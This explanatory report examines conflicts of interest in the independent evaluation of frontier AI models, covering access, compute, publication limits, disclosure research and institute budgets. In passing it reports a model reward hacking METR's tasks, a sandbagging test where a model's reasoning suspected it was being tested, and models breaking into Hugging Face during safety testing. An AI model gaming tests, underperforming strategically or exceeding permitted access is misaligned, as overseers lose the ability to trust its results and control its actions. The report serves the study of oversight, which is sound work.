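# Conflicts of interest and independence in the oversight of privately developed AI

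## Who builds advanced AI and who checks it

A few private companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Regulators, government institutes, expert panels and private testing organisations check whether those systems are safe, but most of them cannot do so without the companies' cooperation. Each company decides who may use an unreleased system, who sees the records of its development and, often, what testers may publish. Older industries have faced the same problem and discuss it as a matter of conflict of interest and independence. Governments faced a different version of it when they developed a technology themselves, such as nuclear technology.

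### The companies and their resources

An AI model is a program that a developer trains on very large amounts of text and other data. Once trained, it can write, code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. The leading ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Universities have almost stopped building advanced AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry alone and one from academia. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a census, but no plausible correction would bring academia level with industry. The number of releases is also a poor guide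 to whose models are best.

Anthropic's finances, which became public in 2026 when it prepared to sell shares, show how much money is involved. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its costs were higher, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported a return to operating losses. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and it ended its first day of trading with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company of that size can outbid nearly anyone who checks it, and it has a great deal to lose from a bad finding.

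The same companies have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems, so outsiders have to ask the developers how such models were made.

### Four kinds of oversight body

"Oversight body" here means any organisation outside the company that checks AI safety or sets rules for it. There are roughly four kinds, and they differ most in what they can compel a company to do.

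Regulators have legal powers. For instance, the European Union's AI Office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

Government testing institutes employ public staff to study and test models, but they generally have no power to demand access to them. The best-known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and the United States has a counterpart called CAISI. Both countries belong to a ten-member network that also includes the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The institutes depend on access that companies can refuse. In questionnaire answers published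 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that it had "granted early access" to versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes. The testing is still more than a formality, since OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to its systems.

Expert panels and standards committees produce documents. The International AI Safety Report, the main example of a panel's work, summarizes existing research on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It is not binding. The American standards agency NIST has proposed a first draft of a general standard for testing AI, which it will submit to the international bodies ISO and IEC. NIST expects to have no more influence there than a typical contributor. Companies can ignore such a standard unless a law or a customer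 requires them to follow it.

Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models or examine a company's safety practices and report what they find. They have only the powers that a contract with the company gives them.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous or whether the protections around it hold. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of what people can achieve with it.

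To test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to decide what to measure, such as whether the model can give technically sound laboratory instructions, and then choose a method. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions graded in a fixed way. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the model's refusals. An uplift study compares how well people do on a planning task with and without the model.

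None of these tests involves making a weapon, so their results are only indirect evidence of the real risk, and someone has to judge how strong that evidence is. CSET cites a RAND Corporation study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. A careless reader could take that as proof either that the model was harmless or that the study was too noisy to detect harm.

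Scoring also requires judgement about which successes should count. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. Excluding those successes cut the estimate by more than half, to about six hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

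### What an outside evaluator needs

An outsider who wants to test a frontier model before its public release needs the model, records of its reasoning, information about its training and past incidents, computing power, skilled staff, and permission to publish. The company controls most of these, though the outsider can buy computing power and hire staff elsewhere. The state controls little, at least outside the EU.

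Before release, the company controls how much access outside evaluators have to its model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and lets the evaluator train the model further on custom data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal states. The depth matters because no set of prompts can cover everything a user might type, so testing with prompts alone can miss a dangerous ability. Companies have a reason to limit access, because deeper access makes the model easier to copy or steal. Charnock and colleagues think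 that precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could probably deal with most of that risk.

Access also depends on how much time testers get. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conditions had not obviously improved by the following summer. Testers in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described getting days where they used to get weeks, often over a single connection shared with other testers that cut them off at a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side."

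Testing a model only after its public release is a poor substitute for earlier access, because filters on the public version can mask what the underlying model can do, and any harm may already have happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should be involved earlier still, since a badly behaved model could do damage during training or internal testing. The law changes who controls access only in some places. The AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models that institutes elsewhere often lack, according to *AI Safety Institutes*.

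Current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and the company decides who may read them. Evaluators who see only the answers can miss evidence that changes the meaning of a result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, against none in the comparison condition.

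Sources disagree about how often outside evaluators get access to reasoning records. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive them, and existing trials are narrow and short. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used them in its evaluations since GPT-5. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI is describing two evaluators at one company. The access it gave them is valuable but voluntary.

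Training and incident data also belong to the company. An evaluator who knows which dangerous subjects were in the training data can guess where to look, and one who knows about past failures can check whether the company has fixed them. Some of those failures happen before release. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Evaluators can get very little in place of the data. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which METR had to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of the most minimal form of disclosure. Companies also often decline to promise that they will not train on an evaluator's test material, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and a test is of little use once the model has trained on it.

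Most computing power for AI comes from the market, where AI companies are both buyers and sellers. By Stanford HAI's figures, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Amazon and Google, itself a frontier AI company, supply much of the rest. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually runs it on the developer's own service, within the developer's usage limits. OpenAI subsidises some of that use with credits, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

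An evaluator who runs out of money early will tend to find a model less dangerous than it is. According to OpenAI, when the British institute raised the amount of text that a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would mean buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

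Publicly funded institutes compete for skilled engineers mainly with the AI companies. *AI Safety Institutes* describes how the British institute hired researchers from large AI companies and later opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent. The state can offer some work that companies cannot, because only government bodies with authority to handle the sensitive information may run tests that touch on national security. Shortages are still normal enough that France's national evaluation institute has published advice, which UK AISI summarises, on what to prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited.

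The shortage of equipment and expertise can limit outsiders to reviewing a company's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. It ran the retraining experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major AI companies could run such experiments. OpenAI changed its procedure after their comments, so the review did some good, but the reviewers had no experiments of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

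The company controls by contract whether an evaluator may publish. In the excerpts that OpenAI has made public, an evaluator must submit research publications for written approval, and anything the evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Under another excerpt, researchers may freely publish non-commercial work on versions that OpenAI has already released to everyone, so the restriction is strictest before release, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published after such a review.

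Some of this may be changing, as key companies have now committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But the companies still control that access. To run its next test, even a competent and honest evaluator may need the goodwill of a company whose model it has just criticised, and this dependence could affect its judgement.

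## What counts as a conflict of interest

An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to run its next test has a conflict of interest, even if all its reports so far have been honest. In the literature, the term describes a person's or organisation's situation, though in everyday speech it sounds like an accusation. Much of that literature comes from medicine, where drug companies fund research and pay doctors.

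### The definition

In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as conditions under which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or the quality of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or family. Thompson (2009) adds in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that most secondary interests are legitimate and become a problem only when they outweigh the primary one. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts people more.

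A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. The OECD's guidelines for the public service apply the same idea to officials, whose private interests could improperly influence how they perform their public duties. For someone who tests AI models, the primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

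Conflicts of interest differ from several related problems. Bias is an actual leaning in someone's judgement. It can come from a conflict of interest, but also from training, temperament or a badly designed test. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation toward its own interest, whereas a conflict of interest can exist before anyone has acted. Two duties can also conflict. An evaluator who finds a way past a model's safeguards may have to choose between warning the public and withholding details that would help an attacker. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation, because neither duty is secondary.

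### Why an honest evaluator can still have one

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest changes anyone's decision. An evaluator who softens a report in return for shares has committed misconduct or bribery, which calls for a different procedure.

People who learn that they have a conflict often answer that they would never let money influence them. They may be right, but Thompson thinks this misses the point, because a conflict is a type of situation in which, from past experience, judgement tends to suffer. Conflict rules exist partly so that nobody has to investigate individual motives. Doing so would be intrusive and would usually fail, because many considerations go into a professional decision and the person who made it may not know which ones mattered. The National Academies also cite research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions, and that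 people can be unaware of the influence. Good character is much less help against influences a person doesn't notice than against temptations they do.

A better reply is "judge my work, not my finances". That would be enough if readers could check the work, but most of them can't, and the experts who can may only manage it after the harm has happened. An honest expert could also give good reasons for either side of many decisions. AI evaluation involves plenty of these, such as which of GPT-5.4's successes METR should count. An evaluator with something to lose could decide a dozen of them in the company's favour without writing anything false.

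### Kinds of conflict

Public bodies commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. The University of Wolverhampton's *Identifying conflicts of interest* gives the example of a lecturer in a personal relationship with a student. The conflict is actual if the lecturer marks the student's work, and potential if the student might later transfer to the lecturer's course. Similarly, a government employee who owns Google shares has a potential conflict while working on office security, and an actual one after moving to the team that tests Google's models.

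An apparent conflict is supposed to be one that only looks improper. Thompson would drop this category. Outsiders can never see motives, so in his view every conflict is a matter of how a situation looks to someone without full information. A separate class of "apparent" conflicts suggests that a real one requires corruption, and it allows charges based on uninformed suspicion. He would limit charges to situations that past experience has shown to be risky, as reasonable people would judge them from the public facts. This seems right, and it matters for AI evaluators because they work in a small field, where critics can find a connection between almost any two people.

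Conflicts of interest can be personal or institutional. An individual overseeing a company may own shares in it or want a job there, while a whole organisation may need the company's fees, computing credits or permission to test. The distinction matters in practice because a colleague can take over from a tester who owns shares, but no colleague is in a better position if the whole organisation needs the company.

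### The secondary interests in AI oversight

Thompson sorts the remedies into disclosure, management and prohibition. Divestment, which means selling the investment that causes the conflict, is a form of management. Recusal is a prohibition that applies to one person and one decision. These remedies suit some interests in AI oversight much better than others.

| Secondary interest | What is likely to help | What is unlikely to help |
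|---|---|---|
| Payment by the company | A fixed fee, whatever the findings; disclosure | Recusal, since the whole organisation benefits |
| Shares in the company | Divestment; recusal until the sale | Disclosure alone |
| Career prospects | Recusal during job talks; a cooling-off period | Divestment, since there is nothing to sell |
| Continued access | A right to access that the company cannot withdraw | Disclosure, recusal or divestment |
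| Donors' holdings | Refusing the gift; a cap on any one donor; disclosure | Recusal |
| Political loyalty | Disclosure; recusal where the party has a stake | Divestment, though a person can resign a party office |
| Ideology | Disclosure; other evaluators with opposing views | Recusal, if most experts hold strong views |

Shares are the easiest conflict to police. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Job offers are harder to police, because they may arrive halfway through an evaluation and nobody has to record them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe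 Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, misses pending offers.

Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research generally charges the companies it tests a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should grow into a normal industry, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are worth less to an individual than a salary, but METR would have to buy them if the companies stopped providing them.

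Donors bring in the same interest indirectly. For example, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* records that 32% of the evaluator's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees.

Political loyalty is more familiar as a conflict of interest in government than among private evaluators. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Developing a conflict of interest management plan for an employee*, written for Australian public servants, includes standing for election and holding office in a party among its sample declarations. The Commission also recognises loyalty to a cause as a possible conflict, but assigns it no typical level of risk because so much depends on the person's role and the strength of the loyalty. Ideology has already become an issue in AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on evaluators for their close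 ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI.

### One evaluator in four situations

Suppose a ten-person nonprofit is testing whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The results are borderline. The staff have to rate the risk as low or moderate, and a moderate rating would delay the release. They have the same skills and data in each of the four versions of this case below.

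METR's conflict policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), has a useful test for such cases. METR lists every potential conflict of the staff who worked on an assessment, along with how they contributed, and asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if all of this were published. The ICRIR, the commission that investigates deaths and serious injuries from the Troubles in Northern Ireland, applies a stricter test. Under its *Policy on conflicts in investigations* (2025), a risk that a fair and impartial member of the public would lack confidence is enough. METR's wording is about staff, while most of the conflicts below belong to the organisation, so its test has to be extended slightly to cover them.

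In the first version, the company pays the nonprofit. The secondary interest is the fee and the hope of further contracts. A reasonable outsider would want to know how large the fee is and what it depends on. If the company pays a fixed sum in advance and supplies 5% of the nonprofit's income, trust might fall only slightly. If it supplies 60%, or pays a bonus for a quick clearance, the assessment fails the test. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, partly addresses this problem. It says evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings and should have no other significant business with the company.

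If the nonprofit takes no money from the company but will need access to its next model in a year, it still has a conflict of interest, though it may look more independent than the paid evaluator. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* counts avoiding a harm as a possible benefit, and losing access would seriously harm an organisation that exists to test models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

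The test gives the right answer here only if someone thinks to disclose that the company could refuse to work with the nonprofit again. A form that covers only payments, shares and relatives has no place for this. If reasonable outsiders knew it, they would probably trust a "low risk" finding less. They might trust a "moderate risk" finding more, since the nonprofit would have reached it against its own interest. Anthropic requires evaluators to be free from financial and operational dependence. Read literally, that excludes any evaluator whose work stops when the company withdraws its permission.

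In the third version, a donor who owns shares in the company funds the nonprofit. The donor stands to lose if a bad finding lowers the share price, and the staff stand to lose if the donor stops giving. But the conflict can distort the report only if the staff know about the shares or guess what the donor wants. The size of the gift and any control that comes with it also matter. Transluce, for example, refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control. Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between investor and evaluator removes the influence, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Most would be suspicious, which would be reasonable if one shareholder paid for most of the work, but less so if the shareholder paid for 2% of it. Either way, the nonprofit can apply the test only if it knows what its donors own.

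In the last version, the nonprofit has no ties to the company, but its director has been convinced for years that AI is very dangerous, or that it is very safe. People disagree about whether this is a conflict of interest. The belief concerns the question under study, so it is hard to call it a secondary interest, and it looks more like bias. But a director who has built a career on a prediction would lose standing, and perhaps funding, if it proved wrong, and recognition is on Thompson's list of secondary interests. The question is also unsettled in medicine. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* includes a person's own beliefs among the secondary interests. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined 54 manuals for writing medical guidelines that deal with disclosure, and found that only 19 define a conflict of interest and that one of those definitions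 covers "intellectual interests".

METR's test gives different results for the convinced director depending on which reasonable person is reading. Someone who thinks the dangers are overblown will distrust the alarmed director but not the relaxed one, and someone worried about AI will do the opposite. By contrast, the fee, the need for access and the donor's shares all push toward leniency, so readers at least know which way to adjust. Recusal would be a poor remedy for conviction, since few people study AI risk for years without forming an opinion. The AI Evaluator Forum more practically proposes that companies admit several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them report where they disagree.

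Real evaluators may be in several of these situations at once, and it is the combination that a reader would have to judge.

### If everyone informed has some tie

Applied strictly, the concept can seem to rule out everyone who knows the subject. The Independent's *Subtle hand of interest* reported that the New England Journal of Medicine found it almost impossible to publish editorials on some subjects when it refused articles by authors with a financial conflict of interest. In dermatology, every possible author had industry research funding, a consultancy or shares.

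AI is a younger and smaller field with closer social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that, under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. But few organisations could replace METR, and some of those would have similar social ties.

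Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to the person's income or the organisation's budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The harm is greater when the primary interest matters more, when the consequences spread further, and when no independent person reviews the decision. By these criteria, a tester who once had lunch with an OpenAI engineer has a trivial conflict, while a small nonprofit that needs the company's permission every year has a severe one. The nonprofit's relationship with the company is continuous, its judgements involve wide discretion, and few outsiders can repeat its tests.

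How to handle a conflict depends on how hard it is to avoid as well as how severe it is. The National Academies would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because nobody else may know how to use it safely. They stress that such cases should be exceptional. Similarly, the *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, sets remedies for its grant-makers that range from telling the other approvers to full recusal, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

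This reply answers the objection, but it also means that a shortage of experts can't excuse every conflict. The shortage may justify using an evaluator who has friends at the company, but not letting that evaluator keep shares in it, because the field loses no expertise when the shares are sold. *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), from the UK's National Audit Office, treats conflicts as a normal part of business in any organisation, but expects public bodies to mitigate or remove the risk once staff have declared them. The risk is that public bodies stop at the declaration. Thompson warns that without sustained, independent oversight, managing a conflict turns into simply permitting it.

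### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure is easy and causes little offence, so it is often the first remedy and sometimes the only one. In theory, readers who learn of a conflict will discount what they are told. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which tested this theory with jars of coins, provides the best-known evidence against it.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full design. The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Advisers closely examined six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion, and made a guess. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict.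 The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of the conflicted groups had this disclosed in large type under the suggestion.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
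| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who read the note discounted the advice a little more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so the people the warning was meant to protect made larger errors. Their earnings also fell, though the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate because they expect the reader to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

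The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate them. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and an undisclosed conflict did estimators almost no harm. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which participants judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates when the conflict was secret and about $52,000 above when it was disclosed. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but they still earned less than when the conflict was secret, $0.87 per house against $1.37. Learning the true prices of earlier houses did not noticeably help them.

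These were small-stakes games, mostly among members of one university, and the advisers' pay rose with the size of the estimator's mistake. An AI evaluator's incentives are vaguer. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced readers who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors. A regulator that reads many evaluations might learn to do this. Most journalists and members of the public could not, and even a specialist would struggle to say how many percentage points to add to a risk estimate to correct for the evaluator's hope of being invited back.

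Evidence on disclosure from medical practice is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. After a 2012 federal law, however, average payments from drug companies to doctors hardly changed, and fewer doctors received larger sums. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, by Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, gives the example of a patient whose doctor admits to earning a fee for each person who joins a trial. The patient trusts the advice less but may find it harder to refuse, because refusing now looks like calling the doctor corrupt.

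Loewenstein and colleagues still think that disclosure is almost certainly a good thing. It works better when a third party provides it, when the reader has time to think, and when an adviser without a conflict gives a second opinion. When disclosure works, it is mostly because it changes the behaviour of the people who have to disclose. After Los Angeles began to publish hygiene grades for restaurants, for example, food-borne illness fell. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers also avoided conflicts when they would otherwise have had to disclose them. Disclosure could deter evaluators from accepting shares, gifts and consulting fees, but it can do little about access, because an evaluator that turns down access has no model to test.

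## Why dependence on company expertise weakens oversight

An overseer that needs a company's models, data and know-how may judge that company less strictly than it otherwise would. The argument for this has five steps, and none of them assumes that anyone is corrupt:

1. AI companies hold most of the knowledge, models and computing power that a judgement about AI safety requires.
2. Overseers cannot replace these at a reasonable cost.
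3. Companies can withhold them.
4. Companies gain from favourable findings.
5. Overseers therefore have a reason to soften, narrow or delay adverse findings.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that companies would use their power against a critic, or at least that overseers fear they would. An evaluator can soften a finding by choosing milder words or a lower rating, narrow it by leaving out the tests most likely to go badly, or delay publishing it until after the release it might have stopped.

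### What the companies know

A frontier AI company knows much more about its model than an outsider does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The company observes the model through months of training and sees how its own staff use it, which tests it failed, and what changed afterwards. An outsider usually gets access to the model near the end of this process.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved when training is complete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Even skilled testing of the finished model reveals little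 about these procedures or about earlier stages of development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing would hold regardless of who made it.

The companies accept that the gap exists, and Anthropic says it gives evaluators deeper access in order to narrow it. But Anthropic will not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Keeping information from malicious actors is a good reason for secrecy. Withholding commercially sensitive information protects the company's business, and outsiders cannot easily check which reason applies to a particular secret.

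Published figures can mislead. According to the United Nations University, reported parameter counts (a measure of a model's size) have stayed near a trillion for three years, while independent estimates of the computing power used in training have kept rising. Someone relying on the published counts might conclude that models had stopped growing, but those counts no longer include several of the largest models.

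Rival companies and open models are the main alternative sources of knowledge. Researchers can download an open model, examine its internal states and retrain it without asking anyone. In doing so, they learn what kinds of failure to look for and practise their methods. But they cannot find out this way whether a particular unreleased model has those failures, or how its developer responded to a recent incident.

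Rivals know more about building frontier models than anyone else outside the company being assessed, but they also have a conflict of interest, since a bad report on a competitor could win them customers. A rival may also have a stake in an outside assessor. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a rival's stake affected an assessment of OpenAI, it would probably make the assessment harsher. That might offset the pressure toward leniency, but the two biases could not be relied on to cancel out and produce an accurate report.

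So outsiders know a substantial amount about AI, and the first step of the argument is too strong if it means they don't. The step does hold for a specific company's unreleased models and internal practices, which are what an overseer most needs to know about before a release.

### What replacing them would cost

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* presents a study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The study found that industry hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. By 2020, industry's hiring of AI research faculty had also risen eightfold since 2006, so universities were losing teachers as well as graduates.

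More recent data from Stanford HAI, however, show that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada going into industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. The number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% in those two years, and nearly all the extra graduates stayed in academia. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities, which seems fair. But the change has done little for governments, which attracted only nine of the 442 graduates who went to a company, a university or a government in 2024. Industry attracted 288 and academia 145.

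New PhDs are only part of the workforce, and public institutes also recruit engineers without doctorates and mid-career workers. But the people they most want to hire may be the hardest to get. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for industry.

Pay must be part of the reason, though the size of the pay gap is harder to establish. Stanford HAI calls industry salaries "lucrative" but does not compare them with public ones. Comparing salaries alone would understate the gap, because AI companies also pay their staff in shares. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that employees usually cannot cash out their shares for a certain period. An engineer who leaves for an evaluator may therefore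 give up a large sum, or keep the shares and have a conflict of interest.

The institutes' budgets limit how many researchers they can hire and how much computing power they can buy. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) set aside £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years. DSIT describes this as money to maintain current operations, and inflation will reduce what it buys. The American centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, has about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and described a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. At a hypothetical cost of $500,000 per researcher, $10 million would pay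 for 20 people and leave nothing for computing power.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. At that rate, it took in as much as the British institute's annual budget in about half a day, and as much as the American centre's in a little over an hour.

Oversight is more feasible than these comparisons suggest. An overseer can test a frontier model without building one, just as the American road safety agency can crash-test cars without manufacturing them. Governments could also spend far more. The £66 million for the AI Security Institute is less than 1% of what DSIT gave Britain's main research funding body in the same year. China offers some evidence that public money can buy serious capacity. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes government-sponsored laboratories there that gave researchers exceptional funding and computing power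 for training large models. However, the study also reports that running large clusters of AI chips takes specialised expertise, which is uncommon in universities because doctoral students often work alone or in small teams.

Overseers cannot replace company resources at present budgets, but this partly reflects a political choice. A government could buy more chips and pay higher salaries, but it could not buy an unreleased model from a company that refused to hand it over. In this respect AI models differ from cars, which a road safety agency can buy from a dealer for testing.

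### How companies withhold access

The British institute learned this early. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the leading companies would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that nobody had settled what the phrase meant. Officials asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by typing in questions. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and feared that other governments would demand the same access.

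Officials then dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. They had realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, and they preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing the access they had. These motives are hard to separate, and the companies' security concerns were reasonable. But the episode shows how dependence can narrow an evaluation before testing begins. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, later said that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could probably only take place inside the companies at that level of access.

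In these negotiations, the institute did get the companies to agree not to log its tests, which removed an obvious way to spy on the testing, and the testers agreed not to enter classified material. Still, Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime".

Withholding access is the most direct pressure a company can apply, but Britain also wants the jobs and investment that AI companies bring. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as its developers intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the project's £27 million. The money supports outside research rather than tests of OpenAI's models, so losing it would not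 stop the institute's evaluations.

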